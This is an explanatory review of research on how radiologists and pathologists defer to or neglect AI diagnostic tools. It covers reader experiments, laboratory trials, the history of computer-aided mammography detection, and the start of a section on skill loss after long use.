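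Agarwal and colleagues estimated how. Their model works with odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. It measures the strength of the AI's evidence by how many times likelier its prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. The version that fitted best was:

log(odds with AI) = 0.26 × log(strength of AI evidence) + 0.88 × log(odds without AI)

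An ideal reasoner with two independent pieces of evidence would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own view nearly full weight and the AI's about a quarter. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect".

The model also includes a second mistake, akin to correlation neglect, in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI makes a prediction that is four times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If this evidence is entirely new, the radiologist should move to 50%, but with the estimated weights moves only to about 30%. However, the radiologist and the AI looked at the same X-ray. If the prediction reflects a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, it adds nothing, so the radiologist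 should stay at 20%, and 30% is too high.

This helps to explain how the same group of people can trust a tool too little on average and still make mistakes by following it. In a borderline case, even a little weight on the tool's output can change a reader's decision. Telling radiologists to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would therefore fix some of their mistakes and worsen others. They need to know when the AI has detected something they haven't, which they can't tell from a probability alone.

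Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. This recommendation depends on how one values radiologists' time and mistakes, and on treating the expert panel as right. It is still awkward for anyone who wants a human in charge of every case, because it challenges the idea that adding a human to a good tool must make it safer.

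### Which radiologists benefit

If only some radiologists were bad at combining their own reading with the AI's output, a hospital could choose the others to supervise its tools. Results varied considerably among radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, with an average of 48% improving with AI on the two main findings.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data from 140 of these radiologists on 15 findings to look for ways to predict who would benefit. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI tools before predicted the benefit. Experience did give some protection in the mammography experiments, but Dratsch and colleagues measured how far readers followed wrong suggestions, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall benefit from a tool that was mostly right.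 An experienced radiologist might resist both good and bad advice and end up no better off.

Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more from AI either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on separate cases, they found no statistically significant relationship between the two. Weaker readers seemed to benefit strongly when the researchers used the same cases for both measurements. That method can mislead because a radiologist who happens to have a bad day without AI will look weak and will probably do better next time, with or without AI.

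The size of the AI's error did matter. Yu and colleagues measured how far radiologists' probabilities were from the expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was within 20 points of the panel, seeing its prediction brought radiologists 0.7 points closer on average. When it was more than 80 points off, they ended up 16.8 points further away. Errors that large were very rare, occurring in 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 assessments in the most accurate group.

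All of these extreme errors were false alarms, in which the AI gave a high probability to a finding that the panel thought very unlikely. Moderate underestimates came with improved performance. This is nearly the reverse of the Nottingham pattern, in which readers handled false alarms well and misses badly. The tools present their output differently, and a chest X-ray prediction of 90% is a much stronger claim than a mark with a score of 35. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from their result, because the size of the AI's error is related to how likely the finding was. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that radiologists can always disregard false alarms.

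Radiologists who know how often they are right may benefit more from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and measured their calibration, meaning how closely their average confidence matched how often they were right. Average accuracy across the 15 findings was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with better calibration improved more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. This is plausible, since someone who knows how often they are wrong can better judge when to take advice. However, the relationship is small and was not statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses, including one limited to 140 radiologists, so it is too weak to use for deciding who should supervise a tool.

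### From the laboratory to the clinic

These experiments establish that even specialists defer to the tool, and the eye-tracking work gives some idea of how. A hospital can't use them to estimate how many patients this deference harms, mainly because of how the cases were chosen. The tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 Nottingham cases, and two-thirds of the women had cancer.

It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Readers who notice that a tool keeps making mistakes should trust it less, which could make deference weaker in the laboratory than in the clinic. The high share of cancers could have the same effect. But the Nottingham readers had little experience with AI-assisted reading and couldn't learn from patients' later diagnoses, which may have made them defer more. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment may also have led readers to trust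 the system more than they should have.

The fixed order of rounds is easier to deal with. In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave most of their radiologists the different conditions in random order. Some read every case under all four combinations of AI and clinical history, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The researchers found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality. That is reassuring for experiments of this kind, but the Nottingham readers did a different task and all had the tool second.

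No patient's health depended on these readings, and people may take less care when nothing is at stake. The chest X-ray data offer some evidence against this worry too. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested did better in the laboratory than in their normal work, so a reader experiment may show radiologists at their best.

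A single session with a new tool also can't show what happens once it becomes familiar. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through the introduction of a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the tool flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%. Because this was routine use and not an experiment, the drop may mean that they stopped checking the flags or that they learned, correctly, that most were right.

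Finally, the experiments test each reader alone, without a second reader or a conference. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening than with standard double reading in MASAI, a randomised trial, so any harm from deference did not outweigh the benefits there. To measure that harm, researchers could repeat Evans and colleagues' hospital experiment with cancers that the tool had missed, and compare how often readers find them with the tool on and off.

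## Experiments and clinical trials in pathology

The radiologists in these experiments mostly had to find a cancer or classify a finding. In the main pathology experiments, participants gave a number instead, so researchers could measure how far advice moves a judgement as well as whether it reverses one. Pathology also has a few trials in working laboratories, where the answers affected real patients.

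### Estimating the share of tumour cells

The task is to look at a piece of tissue and estimate what percentage of its cells are tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's DNA, because each test requires a minimum share of tumour cells, which is 25% for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above the minimum, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

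Pathologists estimate by eye because counting the cells, though more accurate, takes too long. Their estimates differ a lot even without AI. Few pathologists have had formal training in the task, and laboratories lack a standard method. Pathologists can also easily confuse the number of cells with the area they cover. Suppose an image contains 30 tumour cells and 70 inflammatory cells, and each tumour cell is four times as large as an inflammatory cell. The tumour cells then cover 63% of the cellular area but make up only 30% of the cells.

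Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained experts to make this estimate for 20 images. All but three were qualified pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model, highly accurate on about half of the images but with sizeable errors on others.

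This gives four conditions. The table shows the average distance from the correct answer in each, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Estimates were better with AI, and the difference was statistically significant. Some of the improvement could come from practice, though, because everyone had already seen the same images without AI.

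Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% threshold. They measured automation bias by counting cases in which a person was right alone but wrong after seeing incorrect AI advice. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%. In another 29, people corrected a wrong answer after seeing correct advice.

People who switched sides to agree with the AI were wrong more often than right, even though the average error fell. Both can happen because moving an estimate from 70% to 60% when the truth is 55% reduces the average error without affecting whether the laboratory runs the DNA test, while moving one from 22% to 28% can change that decision.

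The countdown did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 in each half of the experiment, but it did seem to make them worse. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. This difference could be due to chance, because individual errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each half. A ten-second timer is also a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from a backlog of cases.

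### What the 7% leaves out

The 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right. How well pathologists work as a safeguard depends on how often they go along with the AI when it is wrong. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for four of the 20 images, for example, the 28 participants would have received wrong advice 112 times, and the 38 reversals would be 34% of those. Including the cases where the AI was right is one reason the 7% looks so much smaller than the losses in the mammography experiments.

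The measure also requires pathologists to make an estimate before they see the AI's output. In a laboratory where that output is on the screen from the start, a pathologist may never form a separate opinion. There is then no correct judgement for the AI to overturn, and nobody notices when the pathologist would have been right alone. The measure also excludes cases in which the pathologist and the AI were both wrong from the start.

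A pathologist who estimates the same image twice without AI will often give two different answers, sometimes on opposite sides of 25%. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals and 29 corrections may be ordinary inconsistency rather than effects of the AI.

### How far advice moves a judgement

*Stuck on Suggestions*, by Rosbach, Aubreville and colleagues, uses the same experiment to study anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a suggested number. The group measures automation bias as a reversal at the 25% threshold, but anchoring is a matter of degree and can occur without a reversal. For example, someone who first estimates 60%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 50% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate but is still above the threshold.

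A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The person in the example moved 10 of a possible 20 points, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each final answer depended on the person's first estimate and on the AI's estimate.

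| Estimates included | Weight on first estimate | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth | 0.64 | 0.30 |

A weight of 0.44 may be reasonable. Someone who receives independent advice about as good as their own opinion should move roughly halfway towards it, and this AI was closer to the truth than the participants slightly more often than not. The 0.30 figure is worrying because it suggests that participants still moved away from better first estimates when the advice was bad. But they gave good advice more than twice as much weight as bad advice, so they weren't following the AI blindly.

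Even these weights may overstate the AI's influence. For example, a pathologist might first estimate 20% when the true value is 40% and the AI's estimate is 38%. If the pathologist looks again two weeks later, ignores the AI and estimates 30%, the formula gives the AI a weight of 0.56, though it had no influence. As with the reversals, a second round without AI would have shown how much of the change came from simply looking again.

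More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience, a difference of about 0.18 between those with under five years and those with over 15. However, only two people were in the lowest band, and relying less on the AI also means using less of its good advice.

People who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the AI, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale, a result of borderline statistical significance, while people who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 a point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured may lead people to align with the AI. But participants rated their confidence after giving each answer, so agreeing with the AI may just as plausibly have made them more confident.

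### When the AI repeats a mistake

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the experiment to study confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Among first estimates that were more than five points off, they compared cases where the AI was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the person's estimate with cases where it was more than 15 points away.

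Pathologists gave a weight of 0.60 to advice that matched their own mistake and 0.43 to advice that didn't. Their average confidence was also higher when the advice matched, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24, so they were more confident in some of the answers that most needed a second look. The exact weights are somewhat uncertain because it is hard to separate the influence of two numbers that are close together.

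Rosbach and colleagues also report that confirmation bias weakened under time pressure, which surprised them. Their test for this looked at how the gap between the final answer and the AI's grew with the gap between the first estimate and the AI's. If people give the AI a fixed weight w, then:

gap between final answer and AI = (1 − w) × gap between first estimate and AI

The measured slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, as it would if w rose from 0.35 to 0.44. People under pressure moved closer to the AI in general, which matches the anchoring result and may be unrelated to confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias could have taken over.

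### Cancers of the larynx

A French experiment comes closer to giving a catch rate than the tumour-cell experiments, which don't give one. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists classify 115 larynx biopsies with and without AI. They randomised which reading came first, which avoids the problem of a fixed order.

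With AI, the pathologists found 88.8% of invasive cancers, up from 82.7% without it. Across 312 readings of slides with cancer, that cuts the number missed from about 54 to 35.

The AI misclassified six of the 39 cancer slides, so the eight pathologists received wrong advice 48 times. They missed the cancer in 19 of those readings and caught it in the rest, about 60%. The same pathologist had found the cancer when working alone in only five of the 19. In the other 14, the pathologist missed it with or without the AI, so most of the shared errors came from slides that were hard for both the pathologist and the AI. These slides had features such as crushed tissue, awkward cuts, or cancer hidden under a normal surface.

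Pathologists also overruled the AI in 15 readings where it had correctly identified cancer, and called the tissue high-grade dysplasia, a precancerous change.

The AI attached a low-confidence label to all six of its mistakes. The less experienced pathologists still accepted some badly wrong classifications, including a cancer classified as normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia, while specialists' errors on these slides were milder. With eight readers and six slides, this is closer to a set of case reports than a measurement of how experience affects deference, but it suggests that a low-confidence label does not reliably stop readers from accepting the AI's mistakes.

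### Trials in working laboratories

Pathologists have no special stain to help them grade these changes in the larynx. In lymph nodes and the prostate, they can often check their visual judgement with immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to colour proteins that help distinguish tumour cells from normal ones, but it is expensive. UMC Utrecht, a Dutch university hospital, puts the cost at about €25 per tissue section, with at least five sections for each sentinel node (one of the first lymph nodes a cancer is likely to reach).

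Two Utrecht trials tested whether AI could reduce this cost. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (2024) covers CONFIDENT-B, on sentinel nodes. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) covers CONFIDENT-P, on prostate biopsies. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers Articulate Pro, a larger English study, and describes how three hospitals introduced Paige Prostate into their routine work.

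| | CONFIDENT-B | CONFIDENT-P | Articulate Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 190 specimens, 100 with AI | 82 patients | 1,613 cases, 1,049 with AI |
| What the pathologist still did | Assessed every specimen | Assessed every slide and ordered stains | Assessed every case, ordered stains and signed the report |
| Use of stains | 32% lower | 45% lower per detected cancer | Fell from 26–40% of cases to 14–24%, depending on the hospital |
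| Time | Significantly shorter | No significant difference per slide | About 30 hours faster turnaround at one hospital, no significant change at two |
| Check for missed disease | Stains on apparently clear specimens | Stains on apparently clear slides | None independent of the pathologist and the AI |

The last row matters most for control. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, by the Utrecht team, explains that staining all negative cases provides a reference standard for finding tumours. If a pathologist and the AI both missed a tumour on the ordinary slide, the stain could still reveal it. The laboratory saved money on the positive cases, because a pathologist who has already found the tumour has less need for a stain.

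The Dutch trials are therefore good evidence for using AI alongside a second check that doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. Pathologists in CONFIDENT-B were up to 30% more sensitive with AI. But neither trial tested what would happen if laboratories stopped staining slides that the pathologist and the AI had both marked clear. Stopping would bring the larger savings, but deference could then do harm.

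Both trials were small and involved few readers. ISRCTN, a registry of clinical trials, lists three expert breast pathologists and two expert urological pathologists, who read cases in both arms. The allocation alternated over time and was not random. In CONFIDENT-P, pathologists in the control arm routinely had stains for their slides, while those in the AI arm requested them when needed and for every negative slide. This change in procedure may explain some of the saving, and pathologists without AI might have saved money the same way.

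### What happened in Articulate Pro

Two of the English hospitals ran a stage in which pathologists completed and locked each report before seeing the AI's output. The output led them to change 21 of 386 reports (5.4%). Local panels judged that five of the changes could have affected the patient's care.

Nineteen of the changes were to the grade, a five-level rating of how aggressive the cancer looks. The final grade matched the AI's in only nine of these cases, and in two it moved in the opposite direction from the AI's suggestion. The pathologists seem to have taken disagreement with the AI as a reason to look again, rather than simply copying its grade.

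This kind of checking takes a lot of work. The protocol required another opinion or a stain in 142 of the 386 cases, or about seven such cases for every report that changed. The third hospital managed only 11 cases this way because the paperwork and compulsory reviews took too long.

In one case, expecting the AI's output weakened a pathologist's initial review, which was done before seeing that output and was meant to guard against deference. The pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious spot, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. Knowing that the AI's output would follow, the pathologist did not order one and locked in a benign report. The AI then flagged the spot, and a stain confirmed a low-grade cancer. The results include this as a cancer found with the AI's help, but Browning and colleagues say that the pathologist would have ordered the stain without the AI.

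In the final stage, pathologists could see the AI's output at any time. Browning and colleagues compared the AI with the final diagnosis, which the pathologist had made with the AI's help, so any cancer that both missed counted as a correct negative. The mix of diagnoses did not change significantly from the period before AI. A large drop in detection is therefore unlikely, but a few extra missed cancers would not have changed the mix significantly.

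The AI also appeared to become more accurate in this stage. At the two hospitals that ran both stages, the share of cases with a final benign diagnosis that it cleared rose from 66% when pathologists locked in their reports first to 87% when they could see its output throughout. The share of cancerous or suspicious cases it flagged rose from 96.6% to 99.5%. Browning and colleagues attribute the change to the small number of benign cases and suggest that pathologists may have been overcautious in the earlier stage. Deference would produce the same pattern, because the AI appears more accurate when pathologists move their diagnoses towards its output.

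In the final survey, the pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function. The fall in staining could mean that the AI spared patients and laboratories unnecessary tests, or that pathologists had started to skip tests that would occasionally have found something. Staining a random sample of the cases that both the AI and the pathologist considered benign would help show which explanation is right. Paige, which makes the tool, helped design the study and write the paper but did not take part in the analysis.

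Pathologists have no test like a stain for checking a tumour's grade. In *Influence of artificial intelligence assistance on Gleason grading*, three specialists graded prostate biopsies alone and then with AI, and changed the grade in 30 of 182 biopsy entries with a tumour. They rarely changed their judgement of whether a tumour was present. They became more confident in their grades, but the reference standard was their own unaided reading, so the comparison can't show whether the new grades were better.

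### Unaided skill after long use

No study appears to have measured how well pathologists perform without AI after using it for a long time. For *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four databases for research on AI and clinical reasoning, including studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI. The only such study among those he appraised was in colonoscopy. He selected studies alone and did not aim to be exhaustive, so he could have missed one. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a 2026 review, warns that pathologists who leave routine screening to AI may lose the ability to spot subtle cases, but it does not report this as a finding.

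Pathologists in all three laboratory trials still examined the tissue themselves, which keeps them in practice and is a reason to doubt that they would lose skill. A reason to expect some loss is that pathologists also learn from the stains they order. When they order one on a doubtful spot, they soon find out whether their first impression was right, and a pathologist who orders half as many stains gets this feedback half as often.

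Researchers could test for skill loss fairly cheaply. The pathologists in Articulate Pro took a grading test before they began using the AI, and at least two of the three hospitals have since adopted AI for routine prostate diagnosis. The same pathologists could repeat the test without AI, on new slides of similar difficulty, preferably alongside colleagues who have never used it.

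## Records of routine use: computer-aided mammography before deep learning

American radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on mammograms for almost two decades before deep-learning tools arrived, so mammography has a long record of everyday use. Pathology AI is too new to have a comparable record. Researchers compared clinics with and without CAD, and a group at City University in London studied what mammogram readers did when CAD missed a cancer.

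### How CAD reached most American clinics

The FDA approved the first system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes software that marks areas of a mammogram for a second look after the radiologist has finished the initial reading. This order was the main safeguard, because a radiologist who reads first and uses the marks only to add findings can detect more cancers without missing any they would have found alone. The device's label said that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" if radiologists followed the instructions, as Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) note in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*.

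Much of the early evidence measured what the software could find rather than how radiologists used it. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* page reproduces the FDA's 2002 summary for a rival system, MammoReader. Radiologists who knew where 327 cancers had later appeared reviewed the women's earlier mammograms, which other radiologists had read as normal. They judged that about a third showed something worth a recall, and the software had marked it in 23% of the 327. Such a mark helps a patient only if a radiologist who doesn't know about the cancer takes it seriously. In a separate test on 300 screening examinations, ten radiologists recalled 15.1% of cases without the software and 18.1% with it.

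Computer-aided detection (CAD) spread more because of payment than because of evidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for under 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2015, Medicare was paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers over $20, which added up to more than $400 million a year nationally. Lehman and colleagues questioned whether anyone should pay extra for CAD. In 2017 Medicare included CAD in the mammogram fee and stopped paying for it separately.

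### What a mark was worth

MammoReader put an average of 3.32 false marks on each healthy woman's set of images. A radiologist reading 1,000 mammograms would therefore have to dismiss about 3,300 false marks. In what Lehman and colleagues call the most optimistic view of CAD, one mark in the same batch would reveal a cancer the radiologist had overlooked.

The ImageChecker had a similar problem. It reportedly marked around 90% of cancers, but it also marked 59% to 77% of healthy cases in British test sets, according to *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). The table compares a tool of this kind with the newer one imagined earlier, which also marks 90% of cancers but only 5% of healthy women. In both columns, 6 in 1,000 women have cancer.

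| | CAD | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women with a mark | 70% | 5% |
| Cancer among marked mammograms | 1 in 130 | 1 in 10 |
| Cancer among unmarked mammograms | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,600 |

A CAD mark hardly changed the chance that a mammogram showed cancer, but a mammogram with no marks was only a third as likely as average to show it. Although readers were instructed to attend to the marks, Alberdi and colleagues also note that the absence of marks was often more informative than their presence.

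### Results in American clinics

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002, according to *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (US National Institutes of Health, 2007). Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. With CAD, 32% more women were called back for tests and 20% more had a biopsy. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0% at those seven facilities, but they saw too few cancers after adopting CAD to rule out chance. Fenton's team estimated that each additional cancer diagnosed because of CAD came with 156 false recalls.

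Seven clinics is a small sample, and their radiologists were still getting used to the software. A second study by Fenton and colleagues covered 1.6 million mammograms in seven states. Yee (2011) reports in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that specificity was again lower with CAD and that sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without it.

Lehman and colleagues used later data, from 2003 to 2009, and only digital mammograms. They compared 495,818 readings with CAD and 129,807 without, by 271 radiologists, and used cancer registries to find out which women received a diagnosis within a year. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without CAD. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined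 to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, was diagnosed more often with CAD (1.2 per 1,000 compared with 0.9). Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

Of the 271 radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without, typically because they worked at more than one site. Comparing each of these radiologists' readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between users and non-users.

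| The same 107 radiologists | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 337,572 | 45,990 |
| Sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

After adjustment for the women's age, ethnicity and time since their last mammogram, the odds that a radiologist recalled a woman with cancer were about half as high with CAD as without it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.29 to 0.97, so the true effect could range from very large to almost zero.

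The result also depends on few cancers. If cancer was as common in this group as in the whole study, about 230 of the 45,990 mammograms read without CAD were of women with cancer, and radiologists missed about 24 of those cancers. At the sensitivity they had with CAD, they would have missed about 39. A different mix of patients could account for the 15 additional missed cancers. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup and point out that radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases.

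### British experiments on missing marks

The London work began with an earlier British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without the ImageChecker. On average, CAD made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) examined the results behind this average in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*.

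Without CAD, the readers made 741 mistakes in 2,994 decisions about cancers. The software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of the 741, so readers who used it perfectly would have gained 10.5 percentage points of sensitivity. In practice, their decisions moved in both directions:

| Cancers | Right only with CAD | Right only without CAD | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD marked the cancer | 147 | 113 | +34 |
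| CAD failed to mark it | 73 | 89 | −16 |

The net gain was 18 decisions, or 0.6 points. Many of the changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, but inconsistency alone would not explain why their direction depended on whether CAD was right.

The trial contained few cancers that CAD had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues put together a set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which CAD had missed. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with CAD. Their results were so poor that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD.

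| Cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No marks at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the missed cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With these six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the entirely unmarked cancers when using CAD and 54% when not using it.

The two groups were made up of different readers, who were not assigned at random. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, although neither difference was statistically significant. They may have been less willing to recall anyone. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers is a rough measure of that reluctance, the missing marks would explain about 12 of the 21 points.

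Ten of the 20 readers who used CAD filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, but it had missed far more. Five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

A reader experiment in the United States found a smaller effect in the same direction. Patient Care reports that doctors found 37.4% of the cancers CAD did not mark when they read without it, and 30.1% when they read with it. For marked cancers, the figures were almost identical (82.7% and 83.1%).

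Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the 50-reader trial to find out which readers CAD helped and which it hurt. They scored each reader's ability to tell cancers from healthy cases when reading without CAD, and scored each cancer's difficulty by how many readers missed it.

- The 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with CAD.
- The six most discriminating readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

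Without CAD, those six had found 40% of the hard cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else. CAD eliminated that advantage. The software helped little with these cases because it had marked only four of the 15.

Povyakalo and colleagues set the boundaries between the groups after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate differences. Some of the six best readers may also have done unusually well without CAD by chance, though Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence, because readers' scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity. Six readers and 15 cancers are still too few to treat the result as more than a hypothesis. If it is correct, it would be a problem for hospitals that rely on their best readers to catch a tool's mistakes.

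### Why CAD failed to help

The simplest explanation, that CAD was a weak tool, accounts for only part of these findings. Its false marks explain why radiologists ignored so many correct ones, but ignoring a useless tool should not have changed sensitivity. CAD was also useful in at least one setting. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a British trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women to have their mammograms read by one reader with CAD, by two readers without it, or both ways. Among women whose mammograms were read both ways, the single reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and the two readers found 199, although the single reader recalled slightly more women.

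Deference could explain a fall in sensitivity, but probably not one as large as Lehman and colleagues measured. Suppose CAD failed to mark 17% of cancers, as MammoReader did in one test. To lose 6.3 points overall on those cancers alone, radiologists would have to find 37 points fewer of them:

6.3 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 37 points

The British gap of 21 points would produce an overall loss of 3.6 points, and the American gap of 7.3 points would produce a loss of 1.2 points. If the rest of the fall is real, it must have another cause.

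Differences between clinics are a plausible explanation. Non-Hispanic white women accounted for 83% of the mammograms read with CAD and 49% of those read without it, so the two sets came from quite different places. Breast density, which makes cancers harder to see, was not recorded for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD and 14% of those read with it. Lehman and colleagues could adjust for ethnicity, but their comparison of the same radiologists with and without CAD did not adjust for density.

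Use contrary to the instructions is better seen as the way deference happened than as a competing explanation. If readers had always finished their own reading first and never withdrawn a suspicion because a mark was missing, CAD could not have caused them to miss any cancers. The London group's colleagues watched readers at work and saw them treat marks as evidence about whether to recall a woman, although the software was only meant to draw their attention to areas of the mammogram. One reader remarked that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Others took the lack of a mark as a reason not to recall. Alberdi and colleagues think that readers may have noticed a doubtful spot and then dismissed it, and they found no direct evidence that readers searched less carefully.

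Nobody knows how often American radiologists did the same. Lehman's data record whether a radiologist used CAD, but not whether they finished reading before looking at the marks. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, say that researchers had largely overlooked how clinics put CAD into practice.

Deference therefore seems to have played a modest part in these results. The American records are solid evidence that CAD brought no noticeable benefit, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

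### What carries over to newer tools

CAD's failure to improve detection is a poor guide to tools based on deep learning. These tools raise far fewer false alarms, so they can be more useful without finding a much larger share of cancers. When one marked mammogram in ten shows cancer, instead of one in 130, radiologists have good reason to take each mark seriously.

Readers may well still defer to newer tools. An unmarked mammogram is less likely to contain a cancer with the newer tool in the table than with CAD, so readers have a better reason to relax. The Nottingham readers also appeared to defer to a modern tool. Readers may also be bad at judging how much a particular tool should reassure them. In the experiment in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists took a system's false-alarm rate into account when it called a mammogram positive,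 but not when it called one negative.

CAD's history also shows the risk of relying on laboratory results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists judged a test set that included cancers missed at screening. They identified cancer in 42% of readings with CAD, up from 32% without it, and their recall rate rose from 17% to 24%. A regulator could reasonably have taken this as evidence that CAD found more cancers but caused more false alarms. Fenton's studies of American clinics found more false alarms but no increase in the detection of invasive cancers. When Lehman and colleagues published their comparison, 17 years after the FDA approved CAD, radiologists were using it for more than four in five screening mammograms.

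## Studies that take the tool away: does unaided skill fall?

The American CAD records can't show whether years of using the software changed how well radiologists read alone. That requires testing the same people without the tool before and after they used it. Four studies come close to this, three in colonoscopy and one in chest CT.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish clinics performed without CADe in roughly the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked detection for three years at a Japanese centre that had installed CADe in half of its rooms, so the same doctors worked with and without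 it.

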